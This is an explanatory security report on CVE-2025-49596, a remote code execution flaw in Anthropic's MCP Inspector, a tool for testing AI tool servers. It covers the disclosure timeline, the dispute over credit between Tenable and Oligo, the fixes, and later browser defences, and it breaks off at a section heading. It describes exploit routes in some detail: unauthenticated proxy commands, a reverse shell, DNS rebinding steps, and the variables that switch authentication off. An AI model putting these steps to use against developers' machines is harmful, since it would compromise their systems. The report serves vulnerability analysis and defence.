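# The remote code execution flaw in Anthropic's MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596)

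## The MCP Inspector and the reporting of its flaw

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's open-source tool for testing the programs that connect AI models to outside tools and data. It had a flaw that let a malicious web page run commands on a developer's machine if the developer opened the page while the Inspector was running. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 13 June 2025, in version 0.14.1. The cybersecurity firm Oligo Security published an account of it on 27 June, and a second firm, Tenable, which had reported it to Anthropic first, published a detailed post on 9 July.

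### The protocol and the tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs an application to pass its requests to other software if it is to look something up in a company database or change a file. Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connector for each data source. With MCP, the application connects to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data in a common format. The application gets a list of tools from the server, gives their descriptions to the model, and calls a tool when the model requests one. OpenAI and Google adopted the standard in spring 2025, and Anthropic donated it to a fund under the Linux Foundation that December.

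In the Model Context Protocol documentation, a server can be either a remote service or a local process. A local server may be just a small script on a developer's laptop. The standard provides the stdio transport for local servers. Under the original 2024 specification, the AI application starts the server as a subprocess, meaning a program that another program launches. The two then exchange messages, one per line. The application writes to the server's standard input and reads replies from its standard output, the plain text channels that an operating system gives to every program. The current specification keeps this arrangement.

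Stdio is simple and needs no network connection. But whoever opens a stdio connection must supply the command that starts the server, so connecting to a server this way means running a program.

Developers who write MCP servers need some way to try them out without a whole AI application attached, and the Inspector fills that need. It has two parts. The Inspector client is a web page, which the developer opens in an ordinary browser. The Inspector proxy is a local program that starts MCP servers and passes messages between them and the client. The division is a practical one, since browsers do not allow a web page to launch programs on the computer by itself. By default the client uses port 6274 and the proxy port 6277, a port being the number by which a machine decides which of its running programs should receive a connection. (On a telephone keypad the two numbers spell MCPI and MCPP, as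 the Inspector's README in the Model Context Protocol project explains.)

In a normal session, the developer starts both parts of the Inspector with a one-line terminal command. In the browser, the developer then enters the command that launches the server under test, such as `node build/index.js`, and connects. The client sends that command and its arguments to the proxy in an HTTP request, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page. The proxy starts the process, connects to its input and output, and relays messages between it and the client. Some developers started the Inspector without asking for it by name. The quickstart guide for Anthropic's Python toolkit encouraged them to run `mcp dev`, which starts the Inspector by default, according to Oligo's account of the flaw, *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025).

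The Inspector has to run commands to be useful, so its security depends on whose commands it accepts. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy could not check who had sent a command. Tenable (2025) describes how its researchers found this. They connected to a dummy server, watched the traffic between the client and the proxy, and saw that the client's request carried no authentication. They then replaced the server's command with `sleep`, a standard utility that only waits, and set a delay of ten seconds. The proxy ran it, even though `sleep` has no connection with MCP.

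Before the fix, the Inspector's README in the Model Context Protocol repository already carried a warning to keep the proxy away from untrusted networks because it "has permissions to spawn local processes". Developers also browsed the web in the same browser they used for the Inspector, and a page from anywhere on the internet can try to send requests to local addresses. A developer who read the warning could easily have felt safe despite this risk, because they opened the Inspector at localhost, the network name for the machine itself (usually the address 127.0.0.1), and traffic to that address never leaves the computer.

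Browsers limit such traffic by origin, which is the combination of a web page's scheme (`http` or `https`), host name and port. A page can normally read responses from its own origin, but it can read responses from other origins only if they allow it. Browsers restrict sending requests much less than reading responses, and the attacks on the Inspector exploited this gap along with others.

### How serious, and how widely used

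The flaw gave an attacker remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. On a developer's computer, this is about as bad as a flaw can be, because the attacker can read whatever the developer can read, install a backdoor, and use the machine as a starting point for reaching other machines on the same network.

The flaw's identifier, CVE-2025-49596, comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each listed software flaw a unique number. Its severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that turns the answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. NIST's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a score of 9.4, which is in the "critical" band. GitHub, which hosts the Inspector's code, assigned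 that score, and NIST has not added its own. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) lists 9.6, only because it uses version 3.1 of the formula and GitHub used version 4.0. Both scores are based on similar answers: the attacker works over a network, the attack is not complex, the attacker needs no account or privileges, and the victim has to do something, such as visit a page.

A CVSS score measures how easy an attack is and how much damage it does, but not how many machines were vulnerable or whether anyone attacked them. The best available evidence of how many were vulnerable comes from Tenable, which reported in July 2025 that the Inspector had over 38,000 weekly downloads from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and more than 4,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because they include automated builds and repeat installations.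 Still, the figure is high for a tool that only developers of MCP servers have much reason to use, and Tenable also reported that several other open-source projects had built the Inspector into their own software.

### From the first report to the fix

In 2024, researchers at the cybersecurity firm Oligo Security drew attention to a browser flaw they named the 0.0.0.0-day, which let public websites reach local services through the address 0.0.0.0. Oligo had also uncovered ShadowRay, a campaign of real attacks. Its attack on the Inspector relied partly on the browser flaw. Tenable had already been in touch with Anthropic for six weeks when Oligo wrote to the company.

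The dated log in Tenable's formal advisory, *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution*, begins on 6 March 2025. Tenable asked Anthropic for a direct security contact that day because its own disclosure policy conflicted with the policies of HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of flaws from outsiders. Anthropic asked what the conflict was. On 19 and 20 March, it asked Tenable to use HackerOne anyway, while Tenable wanted an acknowledgement that its own policy would apply. Anthropic gave way on 25 March and confirmed a contact. Tenable sent the details of the flaw on 26 March, 20 days after first asking for a contact, and Anthropic acknowledged them the same day. The log does not specify which terms conflicted, so readers cannot judge which side was being unreasonable.

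On 17 April, Anthropic answered a query from Tenable, confirming that it had assessed the report and was working on a fix. Oligo's report arrived the next day, with a demonstration that started from a public website, both with and without DNS rebinding. In DNS rebinding, a website's name is switched to a local address so that the browser treats a local service as part of that site. Anthropic told Oligo that another researcher had reported the flaw on 26 March and that it was working on a fix. Lumelsky included this reply in Oligo's timeline, and the date matches Tenable's log, so the order of the two reports is not in dispute.

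Tenable asked in mid-May when to expect the fix and learned on 21 May that it was still in progress. On 6 June it wrote again with information about a "public resource" concerning the flaw and asked for a release date. GitHub reserved the CVE number the same day, according to GCVE's copy of the catalogue entry, *MCP Inspector proxy server lacks authentication between the Inspector client and proxy* (2025). On 11 June Tenable told Anthropic when it expected to publish its advisory. Version 0.14.1 came out on 13 June, and GitHub published the CVE entry the same day.

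The identity of the public resource remains unknown, as Tenable's log gives no title or link for it. The closest candidate from the preceding weeks is *Agentic Danger* (Regalado, 2025), a 22 May post from the security firm Straiker that shows how DNS rebinding can reach MCP servers on a user's own machine. It would fit Tenable's description only loosely, because its target was "Everything", a test server from the official MCP repository, and it does not mention the Inspector. If a usable account of the flaw was already public on 6 June, attackers could have learned of it at least a week before users had a fixed version to install.

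Lumelsky thanks Anthropic for "promptly fixing the vulnerability", and CSO Online's *Critical RCE flaw in Anthropic’s MCP inspector exposes developer machines* also uses the word "promptly". The fix came 79 days after Tenable sent its details and 56 days after Oligo's report. The code change was small, adding 276 lines in ten files, 47 of them in the README. Line counts are a crude measure of the work, because the maintainers had to work out how to add authentication to a tool that thousands of people were used to running without it. But eleven weeks is a long time to leave a critical flaw in a tool's default settings, and "promptly" seems generous even when counting from Oligo's later report.

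The last week also looks different from the ten before it. The CVE number dates from the day Tenable raised the public resource, and the release came two days after Tenable gave a publication date. This suggests that the prospect of publicity sped up the work but does not prove it, since the work had been under way since April at the latest. Tenable did not publicly complain about the pace and thanked Anthropic's security team for its "clear communication", although every progress report in Tenable's log came after Tenable had asked for one.

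### The question of credit

The GitHub advisory for the flaw, whose text GitLab reproduces, credits only Rémy Marot of Tenable. In the first sentence of Oligo's post, however, Lumelsky describes Oligo's report to Anthropic as "leading to CVE-2025-49596 being issued". The post mentions the earlier report only in the timeline near the end, as the work of "another researcher".

Lumelsky's sentence is weak as an account of cause and effect. The day before Oligo got in touch, Anthropic had confirmed to Tenable that a fix was in progress, so the flaw would almost certainly have received its CVE number and its patch without Oligo's report. The sentence is defensible on a narrow reading, because GitHub reserved the number in June, after both reports, and either may have contributed.

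Oligo may still have added something substantial. Tenable's advisory demonstrates the flaw with a command-line request sent directly to the proxy, which requires an attacker who can reach the proxy over a network. In Oligo's April report, the attack starts from a public web page, so the flaw also endangers someone who works at home behind a router. Tenable's July post covers web pages too, but it appeared 12 days after Oligo's post. It is not publicly known whether Tenable's private March report already included them, which would settle how much of the discovery the two firms share.

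Because Oligo published first, some press reports credited it with the discovery. The Hacker News (2025) named only Oligo in connection with the discovery and dated the disclosure to April. CSO Online wrongly called Oligo the firm that "first discovered and reported" the flaw, and heise online's *AI developer tool MCP Inspector* also treated Oligo as the discoverer. In its post of 9 July, Tenable fairly objected that others had publicised the flaw "sometimes without crediting the finding back to Tenable Research". Coverage from around that time, such as Dark Reading's *Agentic AI's Risky MCP Backbone Opens Brand-New Attack Vectors* (2025), credited Tenable with the discovery and quoted Marot.

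NIST's entry for CVE-2025-49596 still reflects some of the confusion. Its references include Oligo's post but neither of Tenable's accounts. GitHub must have added the link to Oligo's post later, because the post was published two weeks after the entry first appeared.

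## How a web page could run commands on a developer's machine

The proxy ran the command named in a request without checking who had sent the request. NIST lists the flaw under CWE-306, "Missing Authentication for Critical Function", a category in a public list of mistakes that lead to security flaws.

The request is an HTTP GET, the kind a browser sends to load a page or an image, and its web address contains everything the proxy needs. The address starts with the machine's name and port number, followed by an endpoint, which is a path where the proxy accepts requests. Labelled values then select the stdio transport and give the command and its arguments. Tenable's test used the command `sleep` with an argument of ten seconds. Lumelsky used a command that creates an empty file in the temporary folder.

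None of these values is secret, and they work on any machine with the default settings, so an attacker could use the same request against any of them. According to Miggo, a security firm that keeps its own database of flaws, several of the proxy's endpoints had no authentication before the fix.

An attacker still had to get the request to the proxy. Tenable describes three ways to do this: a direct request over the network, a cross-site request from a web page, and DNS rebinding.

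### A direct request over the network

A computer usually has several network interfaces. The loopback interface handles 127.0.0.1, while others, such as the Wi-Fi adapter, connect the machine to outside networks. A server program can choose which interfaces it accepts connections on. Tenable quotes the line of the Inspector's code that opened the proxy's port. The line gives a port number but no address, so Node.js, which runs the proxy, accepted connections on every interface.

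An attacker on the same network as the developer, such as office or conference Wi-Fi, could therefore send the request straight to port 6277. If the developer had started the Inspector on a publicly accessible server, the attacker could be anywhere. The victim did not have to do anything. Tenable's researchers used their command-line request to get a reverse shell, a connection that the victim's machine opens to the attacker, who can then type further commands. Those commands run with the permissions of whoever started the proxy.

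This route disproves the assumption that only the local machine can reach a local tool, an assumption that the Inspector's start-up messages encouraged. The messages gave a 127.0.0.1 address for the client but only a port number for the proxy, so a developer had to know Node.js's default behavior to see the danger. Home routers and firewalls often block such incoming connections, which limits the attack, but they do not help when the request comes from the developer's own browser.

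### A cross-site request from a web page

The attacker needs a web page and a developer who opens it while the Inspector is running. A script on the page makes the browser send the request to the proxy on the developer's own machine. Lumelsky suggests a blog post as bait, and a post about MCP would attract the people most likely to be running the Inspector. A later warning in the Inspector's README also mentions malicious adverts, which could let an attacker reach visitors to someone else's site.

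The same-origin policy is the browser rule that limits what a page may read from other origins. Without it, any page could read the visitor's webmail. Many legitimate sites need data from other origins, so browsers also support Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS), which lets a server specify in its reply which other origins may read that reply.

The Inspector's client and proxy use different ports, so a browser treats them as different origins and won't let the client read the proxy's replies unless the proxy allows it through CORS. The maintainers enabled CORS with the default setting of the library they used, which allows every origin. This gave every page on the web the access that only the client needed.

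A plain GET request can start the command without this setting, although Tenable treats the setting as a necessary step in the attack. In Tenable's account, the browser first sends a preflight, a preliminary request to find out whether the server will accept the real one, and the setting lets it pass. The CORS rules require a preflight only for less ordinary requests, such as those with custom headers. The browser sends a plain GET straight away and then checks whether the page may read the reply, but by then the proxy has started the command.

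The command would therefore have run even if the page could not read the reply. *0.0.0.0 Day* (Lumelsky, 2024) reports an experiment in which Oligo's researchers ran a test server on localhost and contacted it from a page on a public domain. The server received and processed the request, and the browser withheld only the response. The researchers also used a single request to run code on a visitor's machine through Ray, a framework for distributing AI workloads. They sent that request in "no-cors" mode, in which a script gives up access to the reply. A stricter CORS setting alone would not have protected the Inspector, because an attacker who gets a reverse shell does not need the proxy's reply.

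This kind of attack is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which one website makes a visitor's browser send a request that another service acts on. In a typical case, the visitor is logged in to a bank, and the browser attaches the login cookie to the forged request. The proxy had no login, so the forged request didn't need a cookie.

The proxy treated any request from the developer's machine as if it came from the developer. As heise online correctly noted, making the proxy listen only on 127.0.0.1 would not have fixed this, because the browser runs on the same machine.

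### DNS rebinding

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use to connect. The same-origin policy compares names, not numerical addresses. An attacker who owns a domain can change the address its name leads to while a visitor has the page open.

Tenable describes the attack in three steps:

1. The developer opens a page on the attacker's domain, and a script on it starts a Server-Sent Events connection with that domain. This is a long-lived HTTP connection through which a server can keep sending messages, and the proxy offers one too.
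2. The attacker changes the domain's DNS record so that the name leads to 0.0.0.0, an address that on some systems reaches the local machine. (Lumelsky notes that the record can also point to 127.0.0.1.)
3. The script reconnects. The browser now reaches the Inspector proxy under the attacker's domain name and treats it as part of the attacker's site.

The attacker has to serve the original page on the same port as the proxy, because the port is part of the origin. After the attacker's domain switches to the proxy's address, the script can read the proxy's replies regardless of the CORS setting, because the browser treats them as coming from the page's own origin.

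The attack works because the browser treats a domain name as the same site even after the name starts pointing to a different server. The proxy could have detected the switch from the HTTP request's Host header, which contains the name the browser requested. In a rebinding attack, that name is the attacker's domain instead of localhost, but the proxy did not check it.

DNS rebinding is less reliable than a plain cross-site request, and Tenable warns that success depends on the victim's browser and operating system. It also gave an attacker little advantage against the unpatched Inspector, which already let every page read its replies. It mattered more for the fix, because a stricter CORS setting would not have stopped it. The maintainers also could not count on browsers to solve the problem. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, still had an open bug report on DNS rebinding seven years after it was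 filed.

### Whether the attack needed an old browser bug

Attackers can exploit the Inspector flaw without the 0.0.0.0-day browser flaw. Tenable's malicious page sends its request to 127.0.0.1, and a direct request over the network does not involve a browser. TechRadar's *Security experts flag another worrying issue with Anthropic AI systems* (2025) wrongly says that attackers "need to chain" the two. The claim probably comes from Lumelsky's post, which presents the attack as a chain of both flaws and uses 0.0.0.0 in its example request.

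The address 0.0.0.0 is a placeholder, which server software uses to mean "all interfaces on this machine". Internet standards forbid its use as a destination, but on macOS and Linux a connection to 0.0.0.0 reaches the machine itself. Windows blocks such connections, according to SC Media's *‘Day’ browser flaw enables malicious requests to local networks*, so Oligo's version of the attack would have failed there. Windows does not block connections to 127.0.0.1 in this way.

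The "decades-old" label comes from a 2006 bug report, in which a user told Mozilla that public websites had attacked the router on their internal network. The report concerned public pages reaching private addresses in general. Google later designed Private Network Access, a Chrome defence meant to stop public pages from contacting private addresses unless the receiving device allowed it. Its list of private addresses included 127.0.0.1 but left out 0.0.0.0.

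Chrome's developers already knew of the gap when Oligo reported it to the browser makers. *Intent to Prototype* (Luo, 2023) had proposed blocking 0.0.0.0 about five months earlier, in November 2023.

Using 0.0.0.0 helps an attacker only if the browser blocks 127.0.0.1. Firefox had never restricted access to private addresses, so an attacker could use 127.0.0.1 there. Chrome's behavior depended on whether the malicious page was secure, meaning loaded over `https`. Chrome 94 introduced a block on private addresses for insecure public pages, according to Luo's *The Private Network Access (PNA) for non-secure contexts deprecation trial is ending*. Some sites had a temporary exemption, which was due to end with Chrome 132 in February 2025.

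Google planned to go further by enforcing preflights from Chrome 130, which would have required a local service to opt in before a page could contact it. Chrome for Developers' *Private Network Access on hold* (2024) announced in October 2024 that compatibility problems had halted the plan. A secure page could therefore still send a request to 127.0.0.1, and an attacker can get the certificate for a secure page for free.

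Sources disagree on whether browsers still allowed requests to 0.0.0.0 when Oligo published its account in June 2025. Lumelsky called the problem "still unpatched" in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. A Techzine article from summer 2024 was titled *0.0.0.0-day in Chrome, Safari and Firefox is finally closed*, but its text reports only that the browser makers had announced patches.

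Apple acted quickly. Finkel (2024) opened an entry, *Block connections to 0.0.0.0*, for the change to WebKit, the engine behind Safari, on 6 June 2024, and the code went in the next day. Firefox took much longer. In *Firefox Blocks 0.0.0.0 IP Addresses*, Mozilla employee smayya said that version 131 of Nightly, Firefox's test edition, blocked the address and that ordinary users would get the block later. But Mozilla's *Remove or update metrics expiring at the end of Firefox 144* shows that the block stayed limited to early test versions. Developers turned it on for everyone in version 144, after Oligo's post, so Lumelsky was right about Firefox.

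It is less clear whether Chrome blocked web pages from reaching 0.0.0.0, because Google's statements conflict. In October 2024, Chrome for Developers said Chrome now restricted insecure pages from reaching that address. But Google's *Chrome 135 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2025), published in March, call Private Network Access an "unshipped" feature that only a company's browser policy could enforce. In *PSA*, a notice to Chrome developers dated 20 May, Thompson (2025) also wrote that enforcement "has not shipped (only DevTools warnings)", referring to warnings in the browser's panel for web developers.

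The two later statements support Lumelsky's claim about Chromium but do not prove it, because they may refer only to the preflights. That reading is hard to reconcile with the release notes, which add that the policies for loosening the restrictions had no effect because there was nothing to loosen.

In Chrome, an attacker targeting the Inspector gained little by using 0.0.0.0 instead of 127.0.0.1. A malicious page could use 127.0.0.1 if Chrome was not enforcing Private Network Access. If Chrome was enforcing it in the form announced in October 2024, the block on insecure pages also covered 0.0.0.0.

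Attackers using an `https` page had another reason to prefer 127.0.0.1 to 0.0.0.0. Browsers normally stop scripts on such pages from fetching unencrypted `http` addresses, but the web standards make an exception for 127.0.0.1 and not for 0.0.0.0. In Chrome, the old 0.0.0.0 bug would have helped attackers mainly against an installation that blocked 127.0.0.1 but did not yet block 0.0.0.0, such as an outdated one.

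### What the severity score measures

GitHub's score of 9.4 is based on eleven ratings, which security databases abbreviate in a line called the vector. Five of them describe how hard the attack is, and GitHub chose the most severe option for four of those five, according to GCVE's copy of the catalogue entry. The exception is user interaction, which GitHub rated "passive". In CVSS, this means the victim does something ordinary, such as opening a page, and does not have to click through a warning or knowingly help the attacker.

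The answer "passive" fits an attack through a web page. The direct request over the network needs no action from the victim, and with "none" in place of "passive" the formula gives the maximum score of 10.0. The official score therefore understates the danger to a developer who ran the Inspector on an open network or a public server. In another respect the score may look too severe, because the formula does not account for how long the Inspector runs. An attack works only while it is running, and many developers would start it for a session and then close it.

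In the other six answers, GitHub rated the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability "high", both for the vulnerable program and for other systems affected through it.

### Exposure and evidence of attacks

Tenable and Oligo both demonstrated that an outsider could run commands through the proxy, and Tenable's reverse shell gave the attacker continuing control of the machine. Lumelsky's post lists data theft, backdoors and movement to other machines as possible next steps. An attacker with a reverse shell could easily do the first two. Moving to other machines on a company's network is less certain, because it depends on which systems the developer's machine can reach and what credentials are stored on it.

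Lumelsky also reports that Oligo found copies of the Inspector exposed to the internet and open to immediate attack. Such machines are easy to identify because the proxy's replies have a distinctive pattern. The finding shows that some people ran the tool in the way its README warned against, but Lumelsky does not say how many exposed copies there were or who owned them.

There is no known public report of a real attack through the flaw, and neither Tenable nor Oligo described one. The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" in the CVE entry on 13 June, but that was only 21 minutes after GitHub published the entry, so the mark doesn't cover the following weeks. Fluid Attacks, a security firm with its own database of flaws, lists an Exploit Prediction Scoring System score of about 0.2%, which is a statistical model's estimate of the chance that the flaw will be attacked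 within the next 30 days.

Instructions for exploiting the flaw are public. Tenable's page for the CVE links to code repositories named after the flaw, one of them labelled as a proof of concept. The lack of reported attacks is only moderately reassuring, because a victim might have noticed nothing. The malicious page could look like any other, and the proxy would have started a process on the developer's machine, as it does in every normal session.

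## What Anthropic changed, and what browsers changed later

Since version 0.14.1, the Inspector's proxy by default requires a secret token with every request, listens only on 127.0.0.1, and checks which web page a request came from. The token alone stops all the attacks that Tenable and Oligo described, while each of the other two changes stops only some of them.

### The three changes in version 0.14.1

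The proxy creates a random session token each time it starts and prints it in the developer's terminal. Every request must carry the token in its Authorization header, the standard place for credentials in an HTTP request, according to the README in Model Context Protocol's *Merge commit from fork*. The README's sample token has 64 hexadecimal digits, so an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing one. A malicious page cannot look the token up either, because it has no access to the terminal and the browser prevents pages with a different origin from reading the Inspector client's stored data.

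The proxy now listens only on 127.0.0.1, so other machines cannot connect to it directly. This change does not block requests from the developer's own browser.

The third change is a check on the Origin header, which contains the origin of the page that sent a request. The proxy compares it with a list of allowed origins, which by default covers only the Inspector client. A script on a web page cannot alter this header, but an attacker who connects without a browser can set it to anything.

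| Change | Direct request over the network | Cross-site request from a web page | DNS rebinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session token | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Listening on 127.0.0.1 only | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Origin check | No effect | Stops it if the request has an Origin header | Stops it if the request has an Origin header |

Browsers omit the Origin header from a GET request to the page's own origin, and after DNS rebinding the browser treats the proxy as that origin. They also omit it from a cross-site GET in "no-cors" mode, the kind of request Oligo had used in its earlier attack on Ray. The old proxy accepted commands in a plain GET, so an attacker could have used either kind of request to send a command without an Origin header.

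Lumelsky writes that the origin check "mitigates the browser attack vectors completely". That is true only if the proxy rejects requests that have no Origin header, which the README does not specify. MCP's TypeScript toolkit, separate code for building servers, lets such requests through. Model Context Protocol's *server/middleware/originValidation*, the reference page for the toolkit's origin check, tells developers to check the Host header as well.

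Lumelsky also writes that the Inspector fix verifies the Host header, which would stop DNS rebinding. This is probably a mistake, because the README and Tenable's list of the changes mention only origins. The dependable defence against DNS rebinding in version 0.14.1 is therefore the token, which the attacker's page doesn't have even if it reaches the proxy.

Version 2 of the Inspector replaced the original design in 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, its server inserts the token into the Inspector's web page each time the page loads, so that a bookmark or a reload keeps working. A page using DNS rebinding could otherwise load the Inspector's page and read the token, so version 2 checks the Host header and accepts only localhost, numerical addresses and names the user has approved. Numerical addresses are safe to accept because DNS rebinding needs a domain name.

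The same convenience makes the token less useful on a network. The Model Context Protocol instructions for Docker warn that if a developer runs version 2 in a container and opens its port to all interfaces, anyone who can reach the port can load the page and get the token. The token still stops ordinary malicious websites, because they cannot read the Inspector's page.

### What the fix cost users, and how they can undo it

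Before the fix, the Inspector opened in the browser automatically, ready to use. From version 0.14.1, the developer had to open a link from the terminal that included the token, or paste the token into the Inspector's configuration panel. Anyone who opened `localhost:6274` without the token got a connection error with a prompt to check that they had added it. Links from earlier sessions didn't work either, because the Inspector generated a new token each time it started.

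The start-up script in version 0.14.1 gave developers a reason to turn authentication off, because it opened the browser automatically only if they did. Later releases of version 1 removed that reason by opening the browser with the authentication token filled in, according to the updated README in a copy of the Model Context Protocol repository.

Developers can undo each defence with an environment variable, a named value that they set before starting a program:

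- `DANGEROUSLY_OMIT_AUTH=true` turns off the token, which leaves the origin check as the main obstacle to a malicious page.
- `HOST=0.0.0.0` makes the proxy listen on every network interface again, although requests still need the token.
- `ALLOWED_ORIGINS` sets the list of origins that may contact the proxy. Pages on the list still need the token too.

The first of these is the most damaging on its own. Combined with the second, it makes the direct attack that Tenable demonstrated possible again. In version 2, listening on all interfaces also requires setting `DANGEROUSLY_BIND_ALL_INTERFACES`. Model Context Protocol's *Configuration and flags* tells users never to combine that setting with `DANGEROUSLY_OMIT_AUTH`. But version 2 requires no such confirmation to listen on one specific network address, on the reasoning that typing an address is already a deliberate choice.

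### Secure defaults and written warnings

The fix left the README's warning about untrusted networks unchanged. That warning did not cover attacks through the browser, and developers who started the Inspector with `mcp dev` had little reason to read it.

Lumelsky uses the fix to argue for secure defaults over written warnings, which leave users responsible for securing the software and work only if users read the documentation. Secure defaults protect even people who have read nothing, and anyone who wants less protection has to choose it explicitly. Lumelsky blames reliance on warnings for real attacks such as ShadowRay.

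The post's example of a good default is Jupyter Notebook, a tool in which people write code in a web page and a server, often on their own computer, runs it. Like the Inspector, it has to run whatever its user types, so it cannot block dangerous commands, and it also uses a session token to check who is sending them. The comparison is apt, but it makes Lumelsky's praise of MCP as "a great example" of security-minded open source look generous, because until June 2025 the Inspector took the approach that Lumelsky criticises, with a warning in the documentation and no authentication in the program.

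The main argument for warnings is that a stricter default can break software people already use. Google chose warnings for MCP Toolbox, a server that connects AI models to databases. JLLeitschuh (2026) demonstrated an attack on the Toolbox in *MCP Inspector Attack Framework*, a proposed addition to a public DNS rebinding tool. A Toolbox developer replied that users should turn on two options that restrict which hosts and origins the server accepts. JLLeitschuh answered that nobody running the Toolbox locally would add them, and that the insecure default was itself the vulnerability.

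The Toolbox flaw now has its own CVE entry. Debian's copy, *CVE-2026-11624*, explains that both options accept everything by default to avoid "breaking existing setups". The server prints a warning when it starts with either option left open. The warning reaches more people than a README does, but by then the server is already running without protection. Anthropic did accept such disruption with the Inspector, where any script or product that contacted the proxy without a token had to change.

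### Old copies and later flaws

Copies of the Inspector installed before the fix stay vulnerable until they are updated. A developer may have one copy installed globally and others in individual projects' `node_modules` folders. Lumelsky recommends checking all of them, because updating the global copy doesn't update the others. Tenable points out that software that bundles the Inspector needs an update from its own maintainers. There is no public count of the vulnerable copies still in use.

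Updating only to version 0.14.1 is no longer enough. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58444* (2025), published on 8 September 2025, describes another flaw, in versions before 0.16.6, that could let an attacker run commands through the proxy. The attack starts when a developer connects the Inspector to a malicious remote MCP server, which sends back a crafted redirect address (the web address the browser should go to next). When the Inspector client displays the address, a script hidden in it runs as part of the client's own page, which the browser trusts. This kind of attack is called cross-site scripting (XSS).

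None of the three defences from June could be expected to stop such a script, because it runs on the developer's machine, its requests come from an allowed origin, and the client's page has access to the session token. The June fix still prevents outside websites from sending commands to the proxy, but it relied heavily on the client being trustworthy. Connecting to a server whose behavior is not yet known is a normal use of a testing tool, so the attack does not require the developer to do anything unusual.

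The September flaw also makes one piece of Oligo's advice outdated. Lumelsky's post gives a command that installs version `^0.14.1` from npm. Because the version number begins with zero, the caret allows later 0.14 releases but not 0.15 or above. A developer who runs that command today is protected from the June flaw but not the September one.

GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* lists only these two flaws in the official package. Version 1 still gets security fixes but no other updates, according to Zuplo's *MCP Inspector*, a vendor's summary of the release notes.

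The original weakness reappeared in an unofficial copy of the Inspector in August 2026. OSV's *MAL-2026-13414* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, describes the npm package `@atom8n/inspector`, which lists Anthropic as its author. Its code has the entire origin check disabled and leaves authentication off unless the user sets `DANGEROUSLY_OMIT_AUTH` to "false", so any website could send commands to its proxy.

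OSV classifies the package as malicious and calls the changes intentional. The package was equally dangerous to anyone who installed it whatever the motive, but the evidence of malicious intent is inconclusive. The entry describes no code that steals data or contacts an attacker, and a developer who removed the defences for convenience might have produced something similar.

### Local Network Access

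Browser makers have since added a defence, called Local Network Access, that also covers old copies of the Inspector. It requires public websites to get the user's permission before contacting local addresses. Google introduced it in Chrome 142 in October 2025, and Microsoft followed in Edge 143. Mozilla began a gradual rollout in desktop Firefox with version 151, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), and turned the rule on by default in version 153 in July 2026.

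Local Network Access replaces Private Network Access, a plan Chrome halted, which depended on local services opting in. Under the new rule, the browser instead asks the user for permission before a website can connect to a local service. The service needs no update, so the rule can protect a copy of the Inspector that its owner has forgotten.

If a script on a malicious page loaded over `https` sends a request to the Inspector at 127.0.0.1, the browser now shows a permission prompt, and the command does not run unless the developer agrees. Requests from an insecure page fail, according to MDN's *Local network access*, a guide for web developers.

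That second outcome applies to DNS rebinding because the malicious page must have the same scheme as the proxy. The proxy uses plain `http`, so the page is insecure and its requests to the local machine fail. JLLeitschuh's test from April 2026 supports this. The rebinding attack on Google's Toolbox still worked, but not in Chrome, which JLLeitschuh attributed to Local Network Access.

The first version of the rule did not cover WebSockets, connections that let a page and a server exchange messages continuously. Google postponed WebSocket coverage from Chrome 144 to 147, according to *Intent to Extend Experiment*, a notice on Chromestatus, Google's tracker of browser features. Firefox added the coverage in version 154, CyberInsider reports. The gap did not help attackers against the Inspector, because its proxy took commands in ordinary HTTP requests, but it left other local services exposed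 for longer.

Whether Chrome's rule covers 0.0.0.0 is less certain. Chrome for Developers (2025) defines a loopback destination as any that "resolves to the local machine", which should include 0.0.0.0 on macOS and Linux, but its examples mention only 127.0.0.0/8 (the block of addresses that contains 127.0.0.1) and the equivalent in the newer IPv6 system. The question matters less in Firefox, because version 144 had already blocked 0.0.0.0 for everyone.

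Safari users cannot rely on the rule. The Chromestatus notice lists "No signal" for WebKit, meaning the project had taken no public position on the proposal. Apple's 2024 change blocks 0.0.0.0 but not 127.0.0.1.

An unpatched Inspector is not safe even in a browser with the rule. The rule cannot affect a direct request over the network. A developer may also grant permission to a site that seems to have a good reason to ask, such as one offering to test a local MCP server. Since version 145, Chrome has had separate permissions for the user's own machine and for other devices on the network, so letting a site find a printer no longer gives it access to local programs.

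A malicious page could probably still attack an unpatched Inspector by redirecting the browser tab to the proxy's address with a command in it. MDN's list of restricted requests includes scripts, images and pages embedded in other pages, but not top-level navigation, in which the whole tab moves to a new address. The old proxy started a command in response to a plain GET, which is what a browser sends when someone follows a link. Version 0.14.1 rejects the attacker's request because it has no token.

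## What the flaw says about the security of AI agent tools

Lumelsky presents the Inspector flaw as a sign of "serious risks for AI teams" and for companies that rely on MCP. One flaw can support such a broad warning only if three claims are true: other AI agent tools have similar flaws, such flaws are common, and they share a cause, which is fast growth with weak default settings. (An AI agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by editing files or running commands.) Similar flaws certainly exist, but it is much less clear how common they are, and the evidence is stronger for weak defaults as a cause than for fast growth.

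### Similar flaws in other tools

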